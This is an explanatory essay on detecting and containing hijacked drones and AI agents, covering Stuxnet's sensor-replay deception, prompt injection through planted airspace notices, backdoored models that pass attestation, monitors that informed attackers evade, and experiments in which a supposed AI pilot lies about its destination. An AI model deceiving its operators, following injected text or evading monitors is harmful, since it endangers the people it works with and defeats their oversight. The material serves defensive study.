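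The earlier one took over the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The operators' screens showed a normal process, and the alarm software received the same recording. The plant's own control program kept running, but it worked from false readings and its commands no longer reached the valves. A residual detector that used those readings would have found nothing wrong.

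The later attack, in 2009, raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them to 120 revolutions a minute and sped them up again. According to Langner, the attack suspended the normal control program, so the last speed stored beforehand stayed in the memory that any monitoring screen would read. The frozen number looked right because the speed is constant in normal operation. Many accounts say instead that this attack, like the earlier one, used the more complex method of replaying recorded values.

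How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). But up to ten percent of the centrifuges broke each year in normal use. Langner warns that the problems could have had another cause, since no outsider knows how many controllers the program infected. Stuxnet probably did break centrifuges, but the analysis of its code is stronger evidence of how it deceived the operators than of how many centrifuges it broke.

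The plant's staff might have discovered the later attack by ear. Langner points out that experienced staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing almost to a stop if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound did not pass through the infected controllers, so the attackers could not replace it with a recording.

A check needs a source of information that the hijacker does not control. A second satellite receiver on the drone is a poor choice, because it picks up the same false signals as the first. Bhatti and Humphreys raised this objection to the backup receivers on ships. A camera image compared with a map would be better, and so would a radar on the ground.

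Whether a source is independent depends on how the hijacker got in. The camera could expose a false satellite navigation reading, but it would be little use if the hijacker controlled the computer that processes both the images and the reading. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) found that an attacker who falsified both the camera images and the other sensor readings could divert a drone a long way without triggering an alarm.

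Another way to expose a recording is to make the machine do something that the hijacker cannot predict. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* lists dynamic watermarking as a defence. In this method, the controller adds small random changes to its commands. Readings that don't show the effect of those changes may be a recording made earlier. Dynamic watermarking could have exposed the 21-second loop at Natanz, but only if a computer that Stuxnet had not infected had sent the commands and checked the readings against them.

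### Checking the software

A team can also check whether somebody has altered the drone's software. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the program, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one character of the program changes the hash, so the drone can refuse software that does not match its signature.

A digital signature can be trusted only as far as the people who hold the signing key. Stuxnet's later version used stolen certificates to pass as legitimate driver software on Windows computers.

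A signature shows where a program came from, but not which program is running now. Attestation is proof that the running code is the approved code. Typically, a protected part of the machine measures the code and sends a signed report to another computer, which compares the measurement with a list of approved versions.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) applies this idea to software agents. Before an agent acts, the system compares the agent's language model, web-search tool and developer's standing instructions with the approved versions. If any differs, the agent does not run. The researchers measured how many attacks failed with and without the check.

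| What the attacker changed | Attacks stopped without the check | Attacks stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | 0% | 100% |
| The tool | 81% | 100% |
| The standing instructions | 27% | 100% |

The perfect scores are not very surprising, because comparing a changed file with the original always reveals the change. The difficulty in practice is keeping the list of approved versions up to date and out of the attacker's reach.

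Attestation does not detect prompt injection. When the drone's AI pilot reads a planted airspace notice, its code, model and standing instructions stay the same. A report that the drone is running the approved software would be true, even as the drone flew to the hijacker's field. Attestation also fails to detect false satellite signals, for the same reason.

A backdoor can also pass a fingerprint check if somebody planted it before the team approved the model, because the approved fingerprint is then the poisoned version's. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that watching the agent's behaviour does not help either, because even after the trigger appears, a monitor that does not know the trigger cannot distinguish the planted response from intended behaviour. That seems too strong for a drone that opens fire on its navigator, since any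 monitor could recognise this as wrong, though too late to protect the navigator.

A hijacked agent keeps its valid credentials, so *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes "behavioral attestation" for AI agents on supercomputers. This method continuously checks that an agent's actions stay within the limits of its assigned job. It assumes that the hijacker has not captured the computer that does the checking, so it too depends on an independent source.

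Such limits work better when the job is narrow. An agent that only summarises weather reports has no reason to send a file to a stranger, and a monitor could easily notice if it did. But a drone whose job includes following vehicles and firing at them can attack the navigator's truck using only the types of action its job includes.

### Setting traps and comparing agents

One way to detect a hijacked agent is to offer it something that only a hijacked agent would use. *AgentShield* (2026) places fake tools and login details among the real ones and raises an alarm if the agent uses a fake one. It also checks the details of real actions against a list of permitted values, such as the accounts the agent may send money to. On a drone, the trap might be a fake command for handing control to another station, which no genuine mission would require.

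*AgentShield* reports that its traps produce no false positives, and it uses the resulting alarms to train a separate program that recognises hijacks in other models and languages. It turned to traps partly because prevention had done badly. It cites Nasr and colleagues, who found that attackers who knew which defence they faced got past all 12 systems tested. Traps may have a similar weakness, since a hijacker who knows which tools are fake can avoid them. A hijacker who needs only the real tools might never touch a trap, and then only the list of permitted values could catch the attack.

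Comparing agents can reveal a hijack that examining each one alone would miss. *PropGuard* (2026) has a language model act as a security analyst and examine the memories, messages and tool results of a whole group. If one agent's memory contains a passage that the others lack, and its answer follows that passage, the analyst flags that agent as compromised. This would work well if a false airspace notice had reached one drone out of four, but not if all four had read it. The analyst also has to read text that the hijacker wrote, so it may itself be open to prompt injection.

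*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that reads every message in a group. The prototype monitored three agents planning a trip. It applied fixed rules, looked for unusual behaviour and could use a language model to inspect the text. It sent alerts to a coordinator that could quarantine an agent. The researchers tested how well it recognised hostile messages and short conversations, but did not test it on agents that conspired with each other.

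Gradual changes are harder to find than a single hostile message. To notice that an agent's decisions have drifted over several weeks, a monitor needs a record of how the agent normally behaves. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, the agent frameworks in use in April 2026 did not keep such records between sessions.

### Why most alarms are false

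If hijacks are rare, most alarms from even an accurate detector are false. Suppose one in every 10,000 missions is hijacked, and a detector catches 99% of hijacks but also raises an alarm in 1% of normal missions. These rates are invented, since no public figures show how often hijackers take over military drones.

A million missions would include 100 hijacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 missions. About 1 in 100 alarms would be real (99 of 10,098), so an operator who knows this has good reason to doubt any particular alarm.

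A detector that caught every hijack would give 100 real alarms instead of 99, and false alarms would still outnumber them by about a hundred to one. Reducing the false alarms helps far more. If the team acted only when two independent detectors of this quality both went off, about half of the alarms it acted on would be real, and the pair would still catch 98% of hijacks. But if both detectors used the same satellite receiver, one fault in it could set off both.

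How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on where the drone is. In an area where the enemy is known to be sending false signals and hijacks one mission in 100, half of the single detector's alarms are real.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per mission is hard to achieve. A detector that makes an independent check every second makes 3,600 checks in an hour-long mission, so it must raise a false alarm in no more than about one check in 360,000. The attack on the simulated drone that drifted 20 metres evaded detectors with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. If that rate applied to each of their 100 checks a second, they would have raised a false alarm about every five seconds, which is far too often for practical use.

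In the same example, the chance that a mission without an alarm has been hijacked is only about one in a million. This is reassuring only if the detector catches 99% of hijacks, including those by attackers who have studied how it works. The yacht experiment and the simulations show that the detection rate can be much lower for a slow attack.

### What a record of good behaviour can prove

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, August 2026) proved that a record of successful missions cannot by itself show that a team is safe. A team that judges a drone by its results instead of using detectors therefore cannot use that record alone to establish that the way it works with the drone is safe, even after a thousand successful missions.

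In this model, a central planner chooses an action for every member of a team. A fixed set of members is compromised. They see the plan and can secretly change their own actions before the team acts. The planner sees its own plan, the resulting score and the new situation, but not what the compromised members did. It aims to choose plans that would still score well if those members took the most damaging actions they could.

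An example adapted from their proof shows the problem. The navigator can drive along a north road or a south road. A ridge shelters one of them from the drone's missiles, but the team does not know which. A hijacker controls the drone and can make it behave or attack. The mission succeeds if the drone behaves or the navigator is on the sheltered road.

Suppose the navigator always takes the north road and the drone always behaves. Every mission succeeds, whichever road is sheltered. The team is safe if the north road is the sheltered one, but if it is the south road, the hijacker can kill the navigator on any day it chooses. The records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which road is sheltered. Knowing that the drone is compromised would not help, and neither would watching it closely, because it behaves well on every mission.

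Choosing the road at random does not solve the problem either. If the navigator takes the north road with probability *p*, the chance of being exposed is 1 − *p* when the north road is sheltered and *p* when the south road is sheltered. These chances add up to 1, so in one of the two situations the navigator is exposed at least half the time. This is true however the team chooses *p*, even after a thousand missions.

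Sun and Wang express the general result by splitting the team's risk into two parts. Let *v* be the best score that any plan could guarantee, *m* the score that the team expects given what the hijacker is actually doing, and *W* the score it could still count on if the hijacker did its worst. Then

*v* − *W* = (*v* − *m*) + (*m* − *W*).

The left side is how far the team's plan falls short of the safest one. The first term on the right is the shortfall against the hijacker's actual behaviour, which the team can learn to reduce from experience. The second term is the harm the hijacker has held back. In the example, a successful mission scores 1, so *v* and *m* are both 1 and the first term is zero. *W* is 1 on the sheltered road and 0 on the exposed one, and the team cannot tell from the record which value applies.

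If a hijacker always does as much damage as it can, rather than holding back, the team can learn from its attacks. Sun and Wang give a method whose total shortfall over *K* missions grows roughly in proportion to √*K*, so the average shortfall per mission falls towards zero. The guarantee is very weak for small numbers of missions, though. With the constants in their proof, the guarantee rules out the team in the two-road example losing every mission only after about five million missions. The method might do better in practice, but the results are mathematical proofs and do not show how it would perform on real machines.

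The method also requires the planner to nearly solve a difficult optimisation problem before each mission, and Sun and Wang do not show that a computer could do so quickly. The number of possible situations and actions must be finite, and the method does not cover a hijacker who takes over different members at different times. The negative result requires much less and holds even in the two-road case, with one step, two members and a known traitor.

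However, it applies only to a team that learns solely from its plans and their results. The navigator could look at a map to find out which road the ridge shelters. The team could also run an exercise to find out what the drone can do when hijacked, since even a thousand successful missions would not reveal this. They would fly it with unarmed missiles while one of their own people played the hijacker and tried to hit the truck.

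## Whether the people on the team notice

An exercise in which a colleague plays the hijacker would test the people as well as the drone. Researchers at Arizona State University ran a similar exercise in a simulator, with an unarmed drone and a pilot the rest of the team believed was an AI. Most teams failed to report the hijack, even though the researchers had told the navigators where to look for trouble.

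### A pilot that denied its destination

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, describes 22 teams, each with two students and a supposed AI pilot, played by a trained experimenter in another room. One student, the navigator, planned the route, and the other photographed targets on the ground. All three communicated by typed message, and the experimenter kept to a small vocabulary like that of a real artificial pilot from an earlier study. Using an experimenter as the pilot let the researchers choose how and when the "AI" failed.

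Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, in two sessions a week or two apart. In every mission after the first, a display lost information that somebody needed, and the pilot misunderstood a message or left a target before the photographer had finished. The schedule in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019) comes to nine failures of each kind per team.

Near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied that it was going there. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, which covers the same kind of experiment, calls this attack a "hijacking" of the artificial teammate.

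 To cope, the navigator or the photographer had to notice and send a message to "intelligence", another experimenter, who then aborted the mission.

Only nine of the 22 teams (41%) noticed the hijack. Teams noticed ordinary failures much more often, at 65% for the displays and 64% for the pilot. The hijack figure is imprecise because there were so few teams, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 61%.

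The three rates also measure different things. Teams were counted as overcoming an ordinary failure if they got a good photograph despite it, but as overcoming the hijack if they reported it. A navigator who noticed the wrong heading but spent the remaining minutes arguing with the pilot would count the same as one who noticed nothing. The 41% is therefore the share of teams that reported the hijack, and more may have noticed that something was wrong.

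Accounts of the experiment differ on some details. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) reports 20 teams. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) places the attack in the last 20 minutes of the mission, whereas McNeese and colleagues place it in the last ten. The difference in timing matters more because it affects how long the teams had to notice the attack.

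### What made the hijack easier or harder to catch

A real team would have less help than the one in the experiment. During training, the experimenters pointed out the dangerous waypoint to the navigator and explained whom to alert if the drone moved towards it. One message was enough to end the danger, and nobody had to decide on their own authority whether to shut down a valuable aircraft.

Other conditions made the task harder. The hijack always came in the tenth mission, which had a heavier workload than the first nine and came at the end of a session of about seven hours. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the deception from the effects of being busy and tired. Each team faced only one hijack, so nobody could learn from a first attempt. The participants were students with an average age of 23, and military crews might do better or worse.

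The ordinary failures may also have made the hijack harder to recognise. By the last mission, every team had seen the pilot misunderstand instructions or move on too early many times. According to Lematta, the remedy was to keep sending the waypoint information or direct the pilot back to the target. A team that mistook the hijack for another misunderstanding would probably have tried the same remedy, giving the hijacked pilot more time to reach its destination.

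### What the successful teams did

Demir and colleagues compared two teams in the last mission. One overcame every failure, including the hijack, and its members wrote to each other more often during each failure. The other overcame only the display failure. Its navigator did not help deal with the pilot's misunderstanding, and its photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed during the hijack or did not know it was happening.

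*The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018) also compared one strong team with one weak one and found that the strong team communicated more effectively and flexibly. A comparison of two teams cannot show that talking more helps people notice a hijack, especially since people who have already noticed one have more to talk about.

The evidence about flexibility is inconsistent. Demir and colleagues measured how much the timing of a team's messages repeated earlier patterns, with a higher score meaning more rigid communication. The scores were close, at 48% for the successful team and 54% for the unsuccessful one, but they describe the successful team as more rigid.

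Lematta looked at more teams and counted messages that were new in content, sender or recipient, leaving out the routine exchanges about targets. The best-performing teams averaged about 46 such messages per mission, the middle group 22 and the weakest group 36. Only the difference between the best and middle groups was statistically significant, and he had relaxed the usual threshold because there were only 19 teams. The weakest teams evidently sent many new messages without much benefit. He had grouped the teams by performance across all the missions, so the groups do not show which teams caught the hijack.

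In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, a later analysis of two Arizona experiments, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues measured how quickly teams changed their messages, controls and flying after a failure. The timing of these changes was consistently related to how efficiently teams photographed targets, but less consistently to whether they overcame the failure.

Having an AI teammate may itself make people communicate less usefully. In the first of the Arizona experiments that Demir and colleagues summarise, a human participant was the pilot in all 20 teams, but the researchers told half the teams that the pilot was an AI. Those teams liked the pilot more and felt less burdened, but they planned less and handled targets less efficiently. In the second experiment, teams with an actual AI pilot asked for information more than they volunteered it. Lematta notes that the human teammates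 seemed to copy the pilot's failure to anticipate what others needed.

This habit would be dangerous in the drone team. If the navigator reports what he sees only when asked, he may never mention that the drone is off course, because a hijacked drone has no reason to ask.

### Air Force officers and a warning aid

The Arizona students had no software to warn them of an attack. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019), Gay, Horowitz and colleagues gave 32 US Air Force officers such software, called a sentinel, while they supervised a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. The sentinel alerted the officer when it found signs of a cyberattack. Across eight scenarios, it sometimes missed an attack and sometimes gave a false alarm.

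The officers handled false alarms well, with 95.3% of their responses rated highly desirable. They did worse when an attack occurred and the sentinel gave no alert: 17.2% of responses were less desirable, and the researchers classed 21.9% as over-reliance on the sentinel. If these two groups do not overlap, about 39% of the responses to missed attacks were unsatisfactory. The percentages match 61, 11 and 14 responses out of 64, which would mean each officer faced two scenarios of each kind, so a few different decisions would have changed the percentages noticeably.

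Such automation bias can lead people to act on a false alarm or to overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded. The officers were much more prone to the second mistake. This is a problem for the drone team because a skilled hijacker will try to keep the detector from sounding an alarm, and the operator may then take the lack of one as evidence that the drone is safe.

However, officers became more suspicious during attacks that triggered no alert, looked for more information and took longer to respond. An alert combined with an attack also made them more suspicious, but an alert without an attack did not. Gay's doctoral dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, suggests that an alert prompts people to search more widely, and that what they find may then make them suspicious.

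This would explain why the false alarms did little harm, since the officers could look around and find nothing wrong. The same habit could mislead an operator whose screen the hijacker controls, as at Natanz, because the operator would see normal readings after a true alarm and dismiss the alarm. Each officer also dealt with only a few false alarms. Where hijacks are rare and most alarms are false, an operator who has investigated a hundred false alarms may stop looking carefully.

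### Does suspicion make people perform worse?

Gay and colleagues found that officers who were more suspicious performed worse, judged by the quality of their decisions and how long they took. This does not show that suspicion caused the poor performance. An attack without a warning is harder to deal with than a false alarm, so it could produce both suspicion and poor decisions. Struggling to decide may also make an officer suspicious.

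How the researchers measured performance also matters. An officer who took time to check before making the right decision would lose credit for speed. How harmful that delay is depends on the machine. A minute spent checking a slow, unarmed vehicle may matter little, but the drone in the earlier example could fire two missiles in that time.

Gay's dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which, read literally, means that more suspicious operators responded faster. The journal article, however, reports that officers took longer when they grew suspicious during missed attacks. The two works may have scored response time differently. Until this is clear, the finding about missed attacks is more useful than the overall correlation.

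Gay and colleagues point out that military operators normally learn to trust their systems. Teaching them to suspect everything would not necessarily help, because an operator needs to move quickly from a vague suspicion to a decision. That requires knowing what to check and how to act on the result.

### Warnings that call for a decision

A warning is more useful if it identifies the part that was attacked. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) notes that the effects of an attack can spread between connected subsystems. An operator might therefore first see a camera pointing the wrong way when the problem is false position data, and waste time on the camera.

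The crew also has to know how soon to act. One proposed monitor for remotely piloted aircraft would respond to some attacks automatically and isolate others until the crew had time for them. The monitor could not determine the best time to respond, so the crew would have to help choose it. Researchers put five two-person military crews through simulated missions to work out how to present the attack, the possible responses and their effects on the mission. Five crews are too few to settle the best design, but the division of work between the monitor and the crew is sensible. The response to an attack on the camera may be able to wait until the drone has left a dangerous area, but the response to an attack on the weapon release cannot.

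People also differ in how they respond to the same warning. SERC, a US systems engineering research centre, set out to develop a sentinel that accounts for the pilot's attitude to risk. It might give a stronger warning to a pilot who tends to carry on regardless, and give a cautious pilot more detail before he abandons a mission. But it would need information about the pilot that a hijacker could exploit.

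### How much trust is too much?

The Arizona teams were wary of their pilot. They wished they had a good way to keep an eye on it, with agreement averaging 4.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.30 for their human teammate. Most teams still failed to report the hijack. Distrust did not help much when people had other work to do and no routine for checking the pilot.

Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. Twelve ordinary failures and the hijack occurred between the two questionnaires, so the fall cannot be attributed to the hijack alone.

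McNeese and colleagues also conclude that low-performing teams trusted the AI less than the others did, but the evidence is thin. Of the questions on which the groups differed significantly, only one concerned the AI. It was about whether people would tell the pilot about their own mistakes, and the clear difference was between the low group, at 3.31, and the medium group, at 4.35. The high group scored 3.79. McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unclear whether low trust led to poor performance or resulted from it.

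How suspicious a team should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the drone is hijacked, *H* the harm if the team lets a hijacked drone continue, and *C* the cost of stopping a sound one. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *C*.

If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the team should stop the drone when the odds of a hijack exceed 1 to 1,000. If one mission in 10,000 is hijacked, the team needs to see behaviour at least ten times as common in hijacked missions as in normal ones to reach those odds.

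A hijack is harder to detect when the drone is unreliable. If a drone that hasn't been hijacked turns the wrong way in one mission out of five, a wrong turn can raise the odds of a hijack at most fivefold, even if every hijacked drone turns the wrong way. A false statement about its destination is better evidence if drones that haven't been hijacked rarely make one. Making the AI more reliable at its ordinary work could therefore help people spot a hijack, but it could also lead them to stop watching.

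Commanders also may not accept the rule, because a team that acted whenever the odds of a hijacking reached 1 to 1,000 would stop about 1,000 uncompromised drones for every hijacked one. They might tolerate this if stopping a drone meant a short pause. If it meant abandoning people who needed the drone's protection, *C* would be much larger and the team would need stronger evidence.

A patient hijacker can exploit the allowance people make for honest mistakes. *Learning to Lie* (2025) tested this with 25 teams of three people who answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. For ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time, and for the next 15 it chose when to lie. The lies lowered the teams' scores and their trust in the assistant. At its earlier error rate, the assistant could give about four wrong answers in 15 rounds without seeming less reliable, and it could save them for the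 most important questions. Trivia players face no physical danger, but people would make a similar allowance for a target recogniser they know to be imperfect.

### Training and procedures

Training can help a team cope with an AI that makes mistakes. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared two training methods with ordinary training in 30 teams, again with an experimenter playing the pilot. In coordination training, the pilot shared and requested information earlier than usual during one practice mission, so that its teammates would pick up the habit. In calibration training, the pilot showed its limitations from the start, and the teams learned to keep trying when it failed.

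Coordination training worked better than calibration training. Teams that received it anticipated each other's needs more, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures, although the researchers had expected it to help mainly with equipment failures. Calibration training kept people's trust in the pilot steadier, but those teams performed no better than teams with ordinary training.

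None of the failures in this experiment was a hijack, so some of the lessons may not carry over. Sharing information early should help, because the navigator would mention a wrong heading without waiting to be asked. Persisting with a failing pilot makes sense if it has misunderstood a message but could do harm if somebody else is giving it orders, so a team needs a rule for when to stop trying.

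Asking questions may help people tell a hijacked AI from one that has simply made a mistake. The public record for *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* includes a summary of a related experiment in which requests for information were particularly important to teams' success during failures. A second summary reports that, under difficult conditions, people volunteered more information to each other but less to the AI. They also came to trust each other more and the AI less. Withholding information protects the team if a drone has been hijacked, but makes further mistakes more likely if it hasn't.

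A hijacked pilot can answer questions falsely, as the one in Arizona did, so people, like instruments, need an independent source to check its answers against. Researchers at Duke University have studied operators who compared a drone's claimed position with what its camera showed. This check suits people well because a road or river in the wrong place is easy to recognise, but it is of little use over open sea or featureless desert. It also takes attention away from the mission, and it fails if the hijacker can replace the video.

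A standing rule could make such checks depend less on how suspicious anyone feels. For example, the navigator might compare the drone's heading with the plan every minute, and the operator might order the drone to stop after any unexplained turn towards friendly people. None of these experiments compared teams with and without such a rule. The Arizona navigators had a simpler rule, to report any movement towards one named waypoint, but most of their teams still missed the hijack or kept quiet about it.

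## Limiting what a hijacked part can do

Because instruments and people both miss hijacks, a careful designer assumes that a hijacker will some day control one part of the drone and works out what that part could reach. The usual precaution is least privilege, the rule that each part gets only the access and authority its task needs. This reduces the hijacker's authority to do harm, the second of the four conditions, though it doesn't keep the hijacker out.

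The drone's target recogniser, for example, needs to read camera images and send labels to the operator. It doesn't need to change the AI pilot's memory or send messages to the weapon release. On a drone with ordinary software it might be able to do both, although nobody intended it to.

### A core that keeps programs apart

The kernel is the part of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. The Linux kernel also contains device drivers, network code and much else, all with complete control over the computer. If an intruder in one program finds a mistake anywhere in that code, they may be able to take over every other program.

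A microkernel is a much smaller core that shares out memory and processor time, passes messages, and leaves most other work to ordinary programs outside it. In the microkernel seL4, a program can do only what its capabilities permit. A capability is a token that allows one kind of access, such as reading one block of memory or sending on one channel, and the kernel keeps these tokens so that programs can't forge them. If the target recogniser has no capability for the weapon release's channel, a hijacker who runs their own code inside the recogniser can't send anything to the missiles.

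None of this would help much if the kernel had bugs. seL4's developers wrote a specification of what the kernel should do. They then proved, with a computer checking the steps, that the compiled program follows the specification and that the specification keeps programs apart. Unlike testing, which can try only some of the possible inputs, a proof covers all of them as long as its assumptions hold.

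The kernel enforces only the separation that somebody has configured. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* how a team from Rockwell Collins, Boeing and several research groups handled this configuration on two aircraft. The engineers built a model of the software that listed every component and permitted connection, and a tool generated the configuration from the model. If the model has no connection between two components, no data should flow between them. The team also wrote its new components in Ivory, a programming language designed to prevent the memory errors that intruders often exploit.

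### The HACMS trials

The work was part of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a program of the US military research agency DARPA. The two aircraft were a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot Boeing helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Each had a flight-control computer and a separate mission computer that communicated with the ground and ran the camera.

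A red team of professional attackers first attacked the unmodified aircraft. It hijacked the quadcopter easily, partly because the radio messages were unencrypted, and broke into the helicopter's software within an hour. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the team then moved from the helicopter's other systems into its flight-control computer, which Boeing's engineers had been confident was immune.

After the rebuild, the red team spent six weeks trying to hack into the helicopter and failed. DARPA then let the team install its own code on the mission computer. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that seL4 divided this computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including the code that communicated with the ground station and the flight-control computer. The other held the camera software, running on Linux, and the red team's code went there. The attackers could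 not get out of the camera partition or disrupt anything beyond it, and they failed again with the helicopter in the air and two test pilots on board.

Cofer and colleagues also report that the rebuilt software stopped two staged attacks during flight tests. In one, a device plugged into the helicopter's USB socket released a virus that tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace by changing its waypoints.

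This is better evidence than most security tests provide. The attackers had the design documents and the source code, had already beaten the old software, and began the last trials from inside the machine. They found no exploitable weakness in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Still, they worked as "friendly adversaries" whose findings helped the developers prepare for the next round, and a hostile state could keep trying for much longer than six weeks. DARPA, which funded the work, is also the source of the claim that nobody has hacked the system since.

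### What lay outside the proof

The HACMS developers assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. They thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a military user may do. If an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, Cofer and colleagues write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". The obvious way to attack a drone with this design is therefore through its team's ground computer.

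The standard that the Little Bird uses for its radio messages helps limit what a hijacked ground station can do, because it gives stations different levels of authority. One may point the camera, for example, while another may also set waypoints. The team used a proof tool to check that the helicopter enforced these levels. If the navigator's tablet has permission only to receive video, someone who steals it can watch the drone's video but can't steer the drone.

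Jamming was also outside the guarantee, since software cannot ensure that a radio message arrives. The helicopter's flight-control computer ran a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. The developers accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. A proof about software holds only if the processor works as its designers describe.

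A more difficult problem is that a hijacked part may misuse connections that the designers permit on purpose. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how the Little Bird's camera can lock on to a place on the ground, calculate its coordinates and have the helicopter circle above it. "So the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself," Cofer said. Someone who controlled the camera in that mode might lead the helicopter astray with false coordinates without leaving the camera's partition. The red team's failure to escape is not evidence against this attack, because the false coordinates would travel over a permitted channel.

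The drone team's target recogniser poses the same difficulty. Separation stops a hijacked recogniser from flying the aircraft or firing a missile, but it cannot stop the recogniser from labelling the navigator's truck as an enemy vehicle, because labelling is the recogniser's job.

Separation also takes a lot of work to add late. DARPA's researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) proposes an easier route for existing drones. It combines seL4 with monitors that run during flight, and it secures MAVLink, a widely used language for messages between drones and ground stations. In a newer project, Collins Aerospace (2025) started with the whole mission system. It demonstrated its drone mission software in a Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer, running on seL4, and plans to apply formal methods further in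 later phases. A single virtual machine protects what is outside it, but the programs inside share one Linux kernel, so only Linux protects them from each other.

### Fixing an agent's actions before it reads

A microkernel can't stop a prompt injection, because the same language model processes both the operator's order and the hijacker's sentence. Even in a perfectly sealed partition, an AI pilot could read the false airspace notice and fly to the hijacker's field, using only the access its designers gave it.

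Some designers of software agents therefore separate the model that decides what to do from material written by strangers. In CaMeL, a design published in 2025, one language model turns the user's request into a short program before the system opens any untrusted material. A second model, which has no tools, reads that material and returns only the information the program needs. Ordinary software then carries out the program's steps, records where each piece of information came from, and checks that record against fixed rules before each action.

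Suppose the operator tells the drone to fly to the ridge and avoid closed airspace. The first model might write a plan with these steps:

1. fetch the airspace notices;
2. extract the boundaries of any closed areas;
3. calculate a route to the ridge that avoids them;
4. fly the route.

The second model reads the notice that all aircraft must land in a certain field. The plan has no step for landing there, and the second model can return only boundaries, so it cannot pass the order on. A rule could also require that landing places come only from the operator. The hijacker still has access to what the AI reads but can no longer choose the aircraft's actions.

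The hijacker can still lie within the permitted form. A false notice that closes all the airspace except a corridor above the team would produce a valid list of boundaries but a dangerous route. One that closes the ridge would stop the mission. The design protects the sequence of actions and controls where information may go, but it can't verify that the information is true. It also treats everything in the operator's order as trusted, so an operator who pastes in a stranger's text may include the hijacker's instructions.

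*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this design with a sandbox. If the sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still send secrets out in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it also checks where the contents came from. It also works with models that the user can't inspect or retrain. However, CaMeL writes its plans in a limited version of the programming language Python, and some features of Python make it hard to analyse a plan in advance or to give strong guarantees about where information will flow.

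An agent that fixes its steps in advance is less flexible, because it can't follow a genuine instruction it finds along the way, such as a notice telling pilots to contact a control tower first. Designers can let the agent make a new plan after it has read something, but then what it reads can influence the plan, and the hijacker regains some of the influence the design removed. For the drone team, the design suits a routine patrol much better than the search for a missing colleague, when nobody knows the next step in advance.

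### Limits within a group of agents

The same idea applies to groups of agents, where a false report to the orchestrator can let an outsider use one agent's authority. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, from the security company Trail of Bits, reproduces such attacks and recommends that designers treat every agent as possibly compromised. Each message would carry a record of the agents and outside sources it had passed through. Before anything ran, a check outside the language models would block forbidden sequences, such as a web page leading to a program being run.

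Asking another language model to approve each step has not been enough, because a hijacker can deceive the checker or reach the agents through a channel the checker does not monitor. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, a model checked text from the web, but the hostile instruction arrived in a web address the user had supplied.

Designers can also limit what an agent may remember and which powers it may hold at the same time. Trail of Bits describes a weather agent whose memory accepts only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" as the user's preference. A hijacker could make the agent show the wrong unit but could not store instructions for later. The company also advises against giving an agent any way to send data out while it has access to untrusted material. These limits do not rely on anyone recognising an attack, so they apply however cleverly the hijacker words it.

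### A guard between the AI and the motors

Some parts need dangerous authority to do their jobs, as the AI pilot must control the aircraft's movement. A safety monitor can limit how such a part uses that authority. The monitor is a simple, separately checked component between a complex controller and the motors, and it overrides the controller when the machine nears a forbidden state. Engineers can prove little about a language model, but they can prove that a small monitor enforces its limits, provided that the model can't alter or bypass it. The separation that seL4 provides makes that condition realistic.

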